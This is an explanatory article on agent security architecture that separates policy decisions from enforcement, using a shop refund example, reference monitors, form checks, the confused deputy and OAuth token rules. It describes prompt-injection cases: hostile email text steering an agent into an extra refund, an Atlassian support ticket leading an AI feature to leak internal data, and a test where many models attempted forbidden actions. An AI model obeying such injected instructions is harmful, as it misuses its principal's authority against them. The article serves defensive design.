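# Splitting policy decisions from input validation across trust boundaries in agent infrastructure

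## How deciding and enforcing are divided in agent systems

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can carry out the actions the model proposes. The model produces only text, some of which takes the form of a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. When the software runs the function, it might change a file, send a message or transfer money. Before that happens, some component must decide whether to allow the action.

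An agent system can split control over an agent's actions between two components. A *policy layer*, usually on another machine, decides whether an action may go ahead. An *enforcer*, placed next to whatever the action touches, carries out that decision by allowing or blocking the action. The enforcer holds no rules about who may do what. The only check it runs itself is a *form check*, which tests the request's structure, types and ranges against a fixed schema. Security standards call the two components the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point, and the division is decades older than language models.

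### One refund, from request to payment

An online shop's support agent can call the function `issue_refund(order, amount, account)`. The shop's rules let Ana, who works in support, refund up to 200 euros, but never more than the customer paid and only to the account used for the payment. Order 4471 cost 80 euros. The customer has returned the goods and wants a refund.

1. Ana, the user, signs in and types "refund order 4471 in full".
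2. The agent software, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, sends the model Ana's words, the customer's messages and a description of each available tool.
3. The model returns a tool call: order 4471, 80 euros, the account that paid. No money has moved yet.
4. The policy layer receives the call together with Ana's identity, looks up her limit and the order, compares them with the call, and returns permission.
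5. The enforcer checks that the order number, the amount and the account each have the right form, confirms that it has a permission, and calls the payment service.
6. The payment service, which is the tool in this case, transfers 80 euros. The result travels back to the model as text, and the model drafts a reply for Ana.

In some systems the enforcer requests the permission, while in others the agent software fetches it and attaches it to the call.

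The natural place for a check is between the model's proposal and the payment. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS's account of its own product, gives the reason: a model can affect the outside world only through the software that runs its tool calls. Suppose the model had proposed refunding 150 euros for order 4471. That amount is under Ana's limit, and the money would go to the right account. A form check would also pass it, because 150 is a number within the fixed range that the schema sets for every refund. The refund would still be wrong because the customer paid 80 euros, and only a component that can read the order would catch the error.

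### Who is asking, and what they may do

Ana's login is *authentication*. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial that fixed much of this vocabulary, defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. In the refund, it establishes only that the person at the keyboard is Ana. *Authorization* is the decision that this principal may take this action on this object now. (Saltzer and Schroeder use "authorize" for the earlier act of granting access, such as the manager setting the shop's 200-euro limit, whereas here it refers to the decision on a single call.) If Ana asks for a 5,000-euro refund, she is still authenticated, even though the request exceeds that limit.

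Agents widen the gap between deciding and enforcing. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe that the person who wants a task done, the component that picks the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. Proof that a request came from a particular agent therefore doesn't establish that the agent is allowed to take that action for that person.

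A *principal* is the person or program on whose authority an action takes place. Saltzer and Schroeder call it the unit of accountability. For the refund, the principal is Ana, even though the model wrote the tool call. The customer is not a principal, although their email prompted the refund and the model reads its text. Surapani and colleagues use the word more broadly, for five layers: the human user, the organization that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools. Authority should never grow as it passes down these layers. Ana cannot pass on more than the shop gave her, and the agent cannot hold more than Ana passed on. Surapani and colleagues map the sources of content separately, because a tool has the least authority but can still supply text that steers the agent. Their example is an email inbox, which the agent has permission to read but which may contain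 hostile instructions.

`issue_refund` has no argument for the requester's name because the model would fill it in, and a customer's message might trick the model into entering the manager's name. AWS makes the same distinction between sources. Facts about the user come from a signed token that the model cannot alter, while quantities and refund amounts come from the model, so the rules have to constrain them. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent's own identity the same way as the user's. The platform attaches it outside the arguments, because an agent that could choose its identity could also avoid the rules written for it.

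### Where the trust boundaries lie

A *trust boundary* is a line between components where the receiver must not assume that what it receives is honest or correct. The refund crosses several such boundaries.

Few designers dispute the trust boundary around the model, which customer messages cross on the way in and tool calls cross on the way out. AWS treats the model as untrusted, reasoning that models can invent harmful actions with full confidence and do not reliably tell commands from data. Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda also treat the prompt, the text that tools return and every argument the agent writes as untrusted. Their guarantees do not depend on whether a bad call results from an attack or from the agent's ordinary pursuit of its task.

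The agent software is a harder case. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) puts the check in a hook, which is code that the agent software runs before every tool call and waits on. Nothing the model writes can skip the hook, but faulty or compromised agent software can, so the paper lists the correct working of that software among its assumptions. Millstone and colleagues place the check in a proxy, a separate program on the only path to the tool, and keep the tool's credential behind it. If the shop's agent software held the key to the payment service, it could pay out with no decision at all. In the example the enforcer holds the key, so the agent software is on the untrusted side along with the model.

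The policy layer and the enforcer may run on different machines under different operators, connected by a network. The enforcer cannot assume that a message reading "allowed" came from the policy layer, or that it applies to the current request rather than an earlier one. The policy layer also cannot assume that the call it examined is the one the enforcer will run. Some designs reduce the problem by combining the two. AWS, for instance, supplies the gateway that intercepts tool calls and the engine that evaluates the rules as parts of a single service.

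### Where the division came from

In 1972 the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Guards and locked rooms could not protect against someone who had a legitimate account and wrote programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed limiting each program to the data and programs that an outside authority had approved for the user on whose behalf it ran. A component called the *reference monitor* enforces this limit by checking every reference a program makes against a list of approved kinds of access. The list can be pictured as a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the allowed operations in the cells.

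Anderson required any mechanism that implements the idea to meet three conditions. It must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough that its analysis and tests can be assured to be complete. The report then applied these requirements to a machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware kept each program inside its own memory, but programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would have broken the size requirement, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. On tampering, Anderson noted only that several attempts to break in had succeeded.

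Anderson also concluded from the second requirement that any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other two requirements itself. If the shop runs a nightly script that sends refunds straight to the payment service, that script is as critical as the enforcer, whether or not anyone realizes it.

Saltzer and Schroeder turned the same demand into a design principle called *complete mediation*, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that remembers an earlier answer to save time. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to each tool call, instead of giving the agent one broad credential at the start. AWS claims enforcement only for tool traffic "routed through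 the Gateway", so the customer must make sure that no other route exists. A companion principle, *least privilege*, holds that every program and user should have only the powers the job needs, which limits the damage when a check fails. For example, the enforcer's credential should permit refunds but not changes to the shop's bank details.

Anderson's monitor received approvals from outside but still did the comparing and the blocking in one place. The idea of separating them came from Hydra, the kernel of an operating system for a Carnegie Mellon University machine with up to 16 processors. Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974), in *HYDRA*, wanted people to be able to experiment with operating systems on it, and they blamed the rigidity of existing systems partly on a failure to separate *mechanism* from *policy*. The kernel would supply mechanisms for creating, sharing and protecting resources,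 and the designers of the systems built on top would decide how to use them. They applied the same distinction to security, writing that "protection is a mechanism; security is a policy". A year later, Levin, Cohen and colleagues (1975) devoted a paper to the separation, *Policy/Mechanism Separation in HYDRA*. Hydra supports separating the two for flexibility, but it did not set out to show that a system is safer when its two halves are designed not to trust each other.

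In computer networks, the decision moved to a separate machine. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (RFC 2753; Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) covers routers that let users reserve bandwidth. Approval depends on factors such as the user's identity and the time of day, and one server can apply these rules for a whole network. The router therefore holds an enforcement point, which sends each request to a decision point on the server, and the router must carry out the decision it receives. Two of the framework's rules matter for agents. First, the router must contact the server even when a request carries no policy information, so that nobody can escape the rules by leaving fields blank. Second, the router may apply local rules before contacting the server. It can refuse a request on its own as long as it tells the server, but a local approval is never final. Likewise, a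 form check in an agent's enforcer can block a refund but can't authorize one.

The terms then passed into general access control. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard language for access rules, defines the decision point as the entity that evaluates policy and renders a decision, and the enforcement point as the entity that requests decisions and enforces them. XACML also names a policy administration point, which creates the rules, as the shop's manager does when entering Ana's limit, and a policy information point, which supplies facts, as the order database does when the policy layer looks up the 80-euro price of order 4471. Without that price, a policy layer with flawless rules would let the call for a 150-euro refund through.

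### Why designers separate the two, and the price

If a shop writes its refund and discount rules into each of its forty tools, somebody has to find every place that mentions them when the manager changes what support staff may do. With a policy layer, they can make the change in one place. AWS says that checks inside tool code are more robust than instructions to the model, but that they become hard to audit and manage once they are scattered. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, so the problem is not limited to shops.

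Keeping a rule in one place makes it easier to change, but the rule can still be wrong. AWS's documentation page *Understanding Cedar policies* has an example much like Ana's, in which only a user called John may process refunds, and only of $500 or less. The rule printed beneath allows only amounts below $500, so John cannot refund exactly $500. The mistake is harmless, since it errs towards refusal, but automatic analysis would probably not catch it. Cedar, the rule language, leaves out loops and stored state so that software can search the rules for contradictions, such as a rule that requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. John's rule differs from the sentence above it but contains no contradiction. Millstone and colleagues make the general point that such checks do not show whether a rule matches what the organization meant.

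Another reason is to keep the rules out of the agent's reach. If the 200-euro limit exists only in the model's instructions, the model has to interpret the customer's message and check its own response, and one successful manipulation defeats both safeguards. This is a strong argument for putting the rules outside the model, but a weaker one for separating decision from enforcement, because a limit written into the payment tool's code is also out of the model's reach. The case for the split has to rest on the other advantages.

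Separating deciding from enforcing keeps the enforcer simple, a goal that goes back to Anderson's third requirement. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that an error that opens an improper path does not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try improper paths, so people have to find it by inspecting the code line by line. An enforcer that contains only a schema and a test for a valid permission is short enough to inspect that way. The complexity moves into the policy layer, which then needs the same scrutiny.

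A policy layer that receives every call can record them all in one place. In Uchibeke's design, each decision produces a signed entry with the agent, the tool, the arguments, the outcome and the time. For order 4471, this entry would prove that the policy layer allowed the payment of 80 euros, but not that the customer received it, since the payment service might have failed a moment later. Yavatkar and colleagues faced the same problem with routers, and required a router to report back when it lacked the capacity to fulfil an approved request. An agent's enforcer needs to report back in a similar way if the central record is to cover effects as well as decisions.

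Splitting decision from enforcement adds a second party to trust and a message between the two. Anderson took protected communication between users and the system as given and left it outside the reference monitor concept. Once the monitor itself is split, the traffic between its parts also needs protection, and RFC 2753 requires the decision and enforcement points to verify each other's identity and establish trust before they communicate. The message also adds delay. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 decisions, which is negligible for a refund but may add up for an agent that makes hundreds of calls in a task. The message can also fail to arrive, and RFC 2753 lists the loss of the server and a break in the network among the cases a design must provide for. Ana's refund would depend on only one program being correct if the limit were written into the payment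 tool, but with the split it depends on two programs being correct and referring to the same refund.

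## What a check of form can and cannot establish

In Ana's shop, the enforcer checks each refund call against a schema and leaves everything else to the policy layer. The value of that check depends on what can be wrong with a call. The call may fail to parse, its values may make no sense, or the person behind it may have no right to make it.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 355 papers, says that the format, meaning and permissions of a model's call "can fail independently". If the model writes the amount of the 80-euro refund for order 4471 as the word "eighty", the call does not parse, because the schema requires a number. An amount of minus 80 parses but makes no sense as a refund. If Ben, who packs orders in the warehouse and has no refund rights, signs in and types the same sentence as Ana, his call parses and makes sense, but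 the shop should still refuse it.

Invalid input and missing permission also call for different responses. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, a tool that receives an out-of-range value returns an explanation so that the model can correct the argument and try again. This helps with a mistyped amount but is less useful in Ben's case, because a model refused for lack of permission should not start searching for arguments that pass.

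A check of form can catch only some of the values that don't make sense. It can reject minus 80 from the request alone, but finding out whether order 4471 exists requires the shop's records. SAP's guidance for developers makes roughly the same distinction, counting type, format, length and allowed values as syntactical correctness and the status of business objects as semantic correctness.

The usual term, "input validation", covers more than checks of form. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that the term means very different things to different people. Its list of properties to validate ranges from correct syntax to business rules and ownership of the data. "Validated input" in a product description could therefore mean that the amount is a number, or that Ana is allowed to pay it out.

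### Two functions with different inputs

*Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for refining agents' tool calls, includes a typical form check. The server parses the call and finds the matching operation in the schema. It then checks that the call has every required field and no undeclared ones, that each value has the declared type, and that numbers and strings stay within their bounds, patterns and lists of allowed values. These steps need only the call and the schema.

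Undeclared fields are easy to overlook. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page, a schema that requires only an object accepts one with any fields, so the tool's author has to forbid extra ones. Otherwise a refund call could include an undeclared argument that nobody at the shop considered but that the payment service reads.

The difference between a form check and authorization lies in what each takes as input:

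```
form(request, schema)                → accept or reject
authorize(principal, request, state) → allow or deny
```

The schema is the same for every caller. *State* is everything else the decision depends on at that moment, such as the rules in force, the price the customer paid and the refunds the shop has already made.

### Why form cannot settle authority

Given these definitions, the argument is short.

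1. The answer of a form check depends only on the bytes of the request and the schema.
2. Ana and Ben can produce the same request, byte for byte. Both type "refund order 4471 in full", and the model writes the same three arguments.
3. Ana may make this refund and Ben may not, so the correct decisions differ.
4. The form check gives both requests the same answer. If it accepts, Ben can pay out money without the right to do so. If it rejects, Ana cannot do her job.

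A check of form therefore cannot decide authorization. A longer or stricter schema does not help, because Ana's request and Ben's would both still satisfy it.

A field for the requester's name would make the bytes differ, but the model would fill it in, so `issue_refund` has no such field. A signed login token would reliably show who is asking, but the program would still have to consult the shop's rules to decide what that person may do, which is authorization.

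The same reasoning applies to identifiers. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, can give the model a handle like `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The Model Context Protocol's guidance is that "a handle is a name, not a capability", where a *capability* is an unforgeable token that both names an object and grants the right to act on it. The server should therefore check the caller's right to the basket on every call. If a server does not authenticate its callers, anyone who holds the handle has access, and the guidance is then to make the handle hard to guess and have it expire. Even then a form check is not enough, because it accepts any string of the right shape, and only the server's records show which strings belong to a basket.

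The argument also works with a single person. Ana's refund goes through on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent sends the same call again. The principal and the bytes are the same, but the shop should not pay twice.

Whether a syntactically valid call should be allowed can also depend on its purpose. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) deals with valid calls that send data where it should not go. In one example, a label derived from a person's income may be used for a financing task but not a marketing one. The paper's monitor blocks a marketing call that contains the label, even if the call leaves out the income figure. The monitor takes the destination from the tool's registration, the purpose from the active task and the origin of each protected item from attached metadata, without relying on the model for any of them.

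### Rules inside a schema

A schema can restrict values as well as describe types. It can limit the account to a list and set a maximum of 200 for the amount, which would stop a 5,000-euro refund without any policy layer. Since its July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol has let tool schemas use every keyword of the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, a common language for such definitions. Those keywords include conditions that make one field's rules depend on another's value.

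A form check can completely enforce a rule that depends only on the request. One example is a rule that the shop never refunds more than 10,000 euros, regardless of who asks or which order it is for.

A schema with a maximum of 200 euros matches Ana's limit, but if the manager may refund 1,000, it is too strict for the manager, and it still accepts Ben's requests. The shop could write one schema for Ana, another for the manager and a third for Ben that rejects everything. Some component would then have to find out who is asking and pick the schema, and that choice is authorization. A list of accounts works even less well, because the only correct account for a refund is the one that paid for the order. If the list contains every customer's account, it allows a refund to the wrong customer. If it contains only the correct one, some program has to rebuild it from the order database for each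 call.

A ceiling or an allowlist in a schema is therefore a policy, and it needs a trustworthy source and someone to keep it current. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server that offers a tool also supplies its schema. That makes sense for describing the arguments, which the server's developers know best. But if Ana's limit is in the schema, an outside payment company could control the shop's rule. The protocol already requires clients to distrust a server's annotations about how a tool behaves unless they trust the server, and a spending limit deserves at least as much caution.

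AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* puts payment thresholds in the policy engine rather than the schema, so that changing a rule doesn't require redeploying a tool.

### Rejecting bad input before other code reads it

A form check is good at keeping malformed requests away from the rest of the system. The best-developed theory of why this matters is *language-theoretic security*, or LangSec. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) treats a program's valid inputs as a language in the mathematical sense, meaning a defined set of strings. The code that reads input is then a *recognizer*, which should accept every string in the set and reject all others. If a recognizer accepts a string the designers didn't mean to allow, the code behind it may carry out steps nobody planned, and an attacker who chooses the string carefully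 can control those steps.

The LANGSEC movement's website sums up the remedy as "Full Recognition Before Processing". The program checks the whole input against an explicit definition before any other code acts on it. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, uses the term *shotgun parsing* for the opposite practice, in which programmers scatter checks throughout the processing code. By the time a check fails, the program has already acted on part of the bad input. An enforcer built this way might open a refund record before detecting that the call contains no amount.

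To estimate how much this matters, Momot and colleagues reviewed the 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016. They judged that 35 would not have occurred if the library had followed LangSec's rules. They attributed 13 of those mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to code that went on processing invalid input. The other 12 vulnerabilities were mostly errors in the cryptography or in the timing of parallel operations, so by their count most of the library's flaws had little to do with cryptography. These are the judgements of people who developed the method. OpenSSL also reads unusually complicated formats, so the share of flaws that the rules would prevent may be much lower for an enforcer that reads three fields.

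Another LangSec principle is to keep the input language simple. A program with a small, fixed memory can recognize a fixed-length format. If the input can be a program in a full programming language, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it is valid. Sassaman and colleagues regard JSON, a text format for nested data in which agents commonly write tool calls, as close to what they recommend. Simplicity also helps in a split system, where the policy layer and the enforcer must interpret each call the same way.

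How much a form check establishes therefore depends on the tool. The Model Context Protocol's documentation includes an example called `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a database query, both as text. Its schema can confirm that the query is text, but a SQL query can read or delete almost anything. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) describes SQL injection as an attack in which the query is valid for the database but invalid for the application that uses it. The paper's remedy is to define the small part of SQL that the application needs and build a parser for that part alone. For an agent, the same advice favours `issue_refund`, with its three narrow fields, over a tool that runs any query.

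Sassaman and colleagues divide the validity of an input into two parts. The parser tests whether the syntax is correct, and the rest of the program has to test whether the input leads to a valid next step in the program's logic. They write that a provably correct parser greatly reduces the code an attacker can reach but does not make the system unexploitable.

### Arguments that a model wrote

MITRE notes that programmers may skip validation altogether for inputs they believe outsiders cannot modify. In an agent system, the arguments of a tool call can look like such inputs because they come from the system's own model rather than directly from a user.

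AWS guidance warns that malformed or hostile values can reach a tool "through ordinary reasoning", with no unauthorized caller involved. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* lists applying schema checks only to user-supplied arguments as a common problem, and treats authorization and validation as separate duties.

AWS's first measure is *strict tool use*, which restricts the model during generation so that the arguments always fit the schema. The second is a schema check just before the tool runs. AWS says strict tool use does not replace this check. Another reason to keep the check in a split system is that the enforcer is on the far side of a trust boundary and cannot confirm that the call came from a model with the restriction switched on.

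AWS also assigns to this second layer any constraint that involves "external state", such as whether the shop has already refunded an order. A fixed schema cannot check such facts. The program around it can look them up, but that is more than a check of form. Strict generation does not check meaning either. Ge and colleagues point out that a well-formed call can still select the wrong tool or contain the wrong argument.

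### An audit of three agent frameworks

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public source code of three common agent frameworks, each pinned to exact versions, to see how far they go beyond checking form when developers add nothing of their own. It looked for a deterministic check of a call's actual argument values that runs before the tool and refuses the call if anything goes wrong. The *capability gate* in the title is a weaker check that determines only which tools the model can call. It is unrelated to capabilities in the sense of unforgeable tokens.

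| Framework | What the default code checks | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists and, in common cases, the arguments have the right shape | All rules about values; callbacks can observe a call but not reliably stop it, and human approval is an optional addition |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | All rules about values; human approval happens only if the tool's author programs it |
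| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list and within the powers of the payment key | Rules about the amount, customer or destination of a particular payment |

All three had a capability gate, but none checked values by default in the way the author was looking for. If a developer relies on the defaults, the software treats well-formed arguments from the model as if they were authorized. It then becomes a *confused deputy*, a program that has legitimate authority and is led into using it for someone who lacks that authority.

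Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with real LangChain tools connected to a simulated shop. A scripted model output contained a call to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's, and the framework made the change. Because the output was scripted, the demonstration does not measure how often models produce such calls. For that, Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models, in which hostile text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in about 60% of trials, and the 15 flagship models did so in about 19%.

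Mellafe Zuvic does not call the gap a vulnerability in the frameworks, because their design makes the developer responsible for such checks. The audit did not cover any checks that Stripe's remote server may add. Nobody at LangChain could know Ana's limit, but a framework could refuse to run a payment tool until the developer supplies some rules. These three frameworks run the tool without any.

### ScopeGate and its results

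The paper's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that combines the policy layer and the enforcer and decides without a language model. It runs each call through five stages. The scope stage refuses any tool that the policy does not list. The authorization stage compares arguments such as the account with lists of approved values. The money stage requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and a ceiling. In the fourth stage, the policy can require tools that change something to have an *idempotency key*, an identifier for recognizing a repeated request, which must come from a trusted source outside the model. The last stage is default deny, so a call goes ahead only if it has passed all the others, and any error counts as a refusal.

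The operator supplies the lists and ceilings. Mellafe Zuvic rules out any policy element derived from model output, even one prepared in advance, because the text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule for judging it.

ScopeGate allowed none of the 48 unauthorized calls in a fixed test suite. In a second, adaptive test, a model acting as the attacker received the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 of the attacker's unauthorized attempts. It also allowed all 10 legitimate calls. The fixed suite is the weakest evidence of the three, because Mellafe Zuvic had already used it to find and repair a flaw. The adaptive test used one attacker with a limited budget, as the paper acknowledges. Ten legitimate calls are also very few. A gate that wrongly refused one legitimate call in four would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

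Tests of this kind also cannot show whether the policy checks the right things. Mellafe Zuvic defines authorization as a decision about a call in the context of a particular principal, but the published algorithm reads only the call, the policy and the idempotency key, and uses no information about the principal. If the shop loaded one policy for everyone, Ana and Ben would get the same answer. To treat them differently, the operator would have to load a separate policy for each. The algorithm does not look up the order either, so under a 200-euro ceiling it would allow the excessive 150-euro refund for order 4471. ScopeGate with a single policy is therefore close to a form check with carefully protected lists, and that protection makes it better than a schema from the tool's supplier but does not make it full authorization.

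A fixed list also cannot show whether Ana asked for this refund. *ToolFence* (2026) checks this by giving a second language model the authenticated user's request along with each proposed call. It can also label each argument value as coming from the user, a tool or the model. The second model can misread a request, an error that cannot occur when a call is compared with a fixed list.

### A limit that failed on something that was not a number

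The fixed suite exposed a flaw in the money stage of an early ScopeGate prototype. Standard computer arithmetic includes a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another value comes out false. The prototype refused an amount if it was greater than the ceiling, so it allowed NaN. The repaired version accepts an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the ceiling, inclusive.

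MITRE's catalogue includes a simpler bug of this kind, in which a shop multiplies a fixed price by whatever quantity the customer enters, so a negative quantity turns the charge into a credit. A rule that only caps refunds at 200 euros would likewise accept a refund of minus 80 euros.

In ScopeGate's case, the ceiling was correct and came from a trusted source. The comparison failed because the code assumed the amount was an ordinary number and never checked. A limit on an amount works as intended only if a sound form check has already established what kind of value it is.

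This matters for the order of the checks in a split system. In Ana's refund, the policy layer decides first, and the enforcer then checks the form. If the policy layer used the prototype's comparison, it would approve a refund of NaN, and only the enforcer's schema could still stop the call. Even if the schema stopped it, the central record would show an approved refund.

The policy layer should check form before it evaluates any rule, because it too reads untrusted input. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* works in a similar order. It rejects unknown tools and fields that the schema does not allow before it examines the values, and it repeats the schema check whenever it has removed or changed a value. The enforcer still needs its own check, because it cannot assume that the policy layer performed one.

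## How a trusted program is led to misuse its authority

Ana, Ben and the shop's customers can't log in to its payment service. The enforcer can, because it holds the key, and it acts on requests that all of these people help to shape. One of them might therefore lead it to misuse that access, making it a "confused deputy", a term from a short 1988 paper about a compiler.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

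In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about 1977. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to STAT, a file in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

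SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license. The debugging output then overwrote the billing information.

Hardy finds a flaw in each obvious repair. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to anything in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the debugging code, and some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to BILL alone, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The debugging code was correct until Tymshare granted the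 license for an unrelated purpose. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Tymshare fixed the problem by adding a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then open the debugging file with the user's authority, so an attempt to open BILL would fail. Hardy was not satisfied. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, things other than files also needed protection, and the changes affected more than one part of the system. The last time he wrote down the rule for when a program could open a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

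### What makes a deputy confused

The billing file was lost because three conditions held at once. First, the compiler had its own authority through the license, without which the operating system would have blocked the write. Second, the user named the target file. If the compiler had chosen it, the output would have gone to STAT. Third, nothing tied the authority the compiler used to the user who had named the file. If the request had run on the user's authority, it would have failed.

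*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition with four parts: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. This fits BILL, but taken literally it also fits STAT. Users presumably had no right to write to STAT either, and the compiler wrote there because they ran it, as Tymshare wanted. Ana's refund also fits, since she can't use the payment key and the enforcer uses it because of her request. Programs like these exist to do things for users that users cannot do directly. Whether a deputy is confused therefore depends on what its owner meant to let this user do through it. The policy layer's rules can record that intent, but a list of who can reach the payment service does not.

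Several other attacks look similar but need different remedies. In credential theft, for example, the attacker uses the stolen credential directly. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) call for secure storage and short-lived tokens against theft. Neither measure would have protected BILL, because the license never left the compiler.

*Privilege escalation* is the general term for gaining more power than anyone granted. A confused deputy is one route to it, and *Type-Confusion Security* (2026) describes the attack as effectively escalating the attacker's privileges. However, the attacker's recorded rights stay the same. A review of roles will catch Ben if he changes his role in the staff database, but not if he gets the enforcer to pay out money for him, because the database will still list him as a warehouse worker with no refund rights.

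*Prompt injection* is text that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content acts with the user's authority. That describes the dangerous cases well, but either problem can occur without the other. Tymshare's compiler was a confused deputy, but it contained no model and handled the file name as its programmers intended. Hidden text that makes a model answer in rhyme is a prompt injection, but it misuses no one's authority.

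A demonstration against Atlassian's connection to AI tools combines the two. As Willison (2025) summarizes it, an outsider files a support ticket containing hostile instructions, and an employee then uses an AI feature that reads the ticket. The feature follows the instructions with the employee's privileges and puts internal data in the ticket, where the outsider can read it. Ana's agent reads customers' messages in much the same way.

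### Possible deputies behind a refund

The agent is the easiest of the shop's programs to confuse. Say the customer who returned order 4471 also placed order 4502, which cost 60 euros, and kept those goods. Text in the customer's email leads the model to propose refunds for both orders. The customer has no right to issue refunds, but the agent can request them on Ana's behalf, and both calls reach the policy layer under her name. The policy layer allows the refund for 4502 because it is below 200 euros, equals the price, and goes to the account that paid. It would have refused if the email had asked for the money to go to a different account. Its rules limit the damage a confused agent can do, but they don't detect the confusion. To stop the refund for 4502, the shop would need another rule, such as one that requires a record of returned goods.

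A gateway can be a deputy too. Suppose a software company runs one gateway for many shops, with a single payment credential that works for all of them. Other shops have their own order 4471. If the gateway takes the shop's name from an argument that the model wrote, a wrong name moves another shop's money. The payment service can't catch the mistake because it receives only the gateway's credential, which is valid for every shop. *Type-Confusion Security* describes a similar failure in a currency exchange built from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A check there passes because it involves only trusted parties, even though an attacker triggered the call. The software company can fix its gateway by giving each shop a separate credential, which the gateway selects based on Ana's login. A request for another shop's order would then fail at the payment service, even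 if the gateway had a bug.

The split design introduces a new deputy, the enforcer. Ben is allowed to look up parcels, so the policy layer will give him permission to do so. An enforcer that checks only whether a permission is genuine would accept Ben's parcel permission with a well-formed refund call, even though the policy layer made every decision correctly. All of Hardy's conditions are present: the enforcer holds the payment key, Ben names the order, and nothing connects the permission to the refund. A payment tool with its own rules might detect the mismatch, but this enforcer has none, so the permission itself must identify the exact request it covers.

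### Shared consent and forwarded tokens

The Model Context Protocol's rules address two confused-deputy problems in which no model is misled. Both arise from OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The service that holds the account has an *authorization server*, which asks the user for consent and issues an access token. The program sends this token with its requests.

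The first problem affects proxies, servers that connect many client programs to one outside service. The outside service may know the proxy by a single fixed client identity, whichever program is behind it. When Ana first agrees to let the proxy act for one program, the authorization server records only that she agreed to the proxy. It may also leave a cookie in her browser so that it doesn't have to ask again. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains why this is dangerous if the proxy also lets unknown programs register themselves. If Ana opens a link that starts a request for an attacker's program, the authorization server can't distinguish it from a request for her own software. It finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker's program gets access to the account as Ana.

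The remedy is for the proxy to ask for the user's consent as well. It must keep a list of the programs each user has approved and check it before contacting the outside service. Its consent page must name the program, list the access requested and show the address that will receive the tokens. The rules forbid the proxy from setting the cookie that tracks a request before Ana has approved it, because an attacker could then get around the consent page. The revision of 28 July 2026 deprecates the self-registration mechanism, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

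The second problem is *token passthrough*, in which a server accepts a token from a client without checking that the token was meant for that server, then forwards it unchanged to another service. Suppose Ana's agent software gave the enforcer a token for the payment service, and the enforcer passed it on unchecked. The payment service might wrongly rely on the enforcer to have checked the token. Its logs might also show the wrong program as the source of the request, which would make an incident harder to investigate. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use the token at the others.

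*Audience restriction* addresses this by recording in each token which service it is for. Under the July 2026 revision, a client must name the target service when it requests a token, and a server must reject any token not issued for it. To call another service, a server must get a separate token and may not forward the client's.

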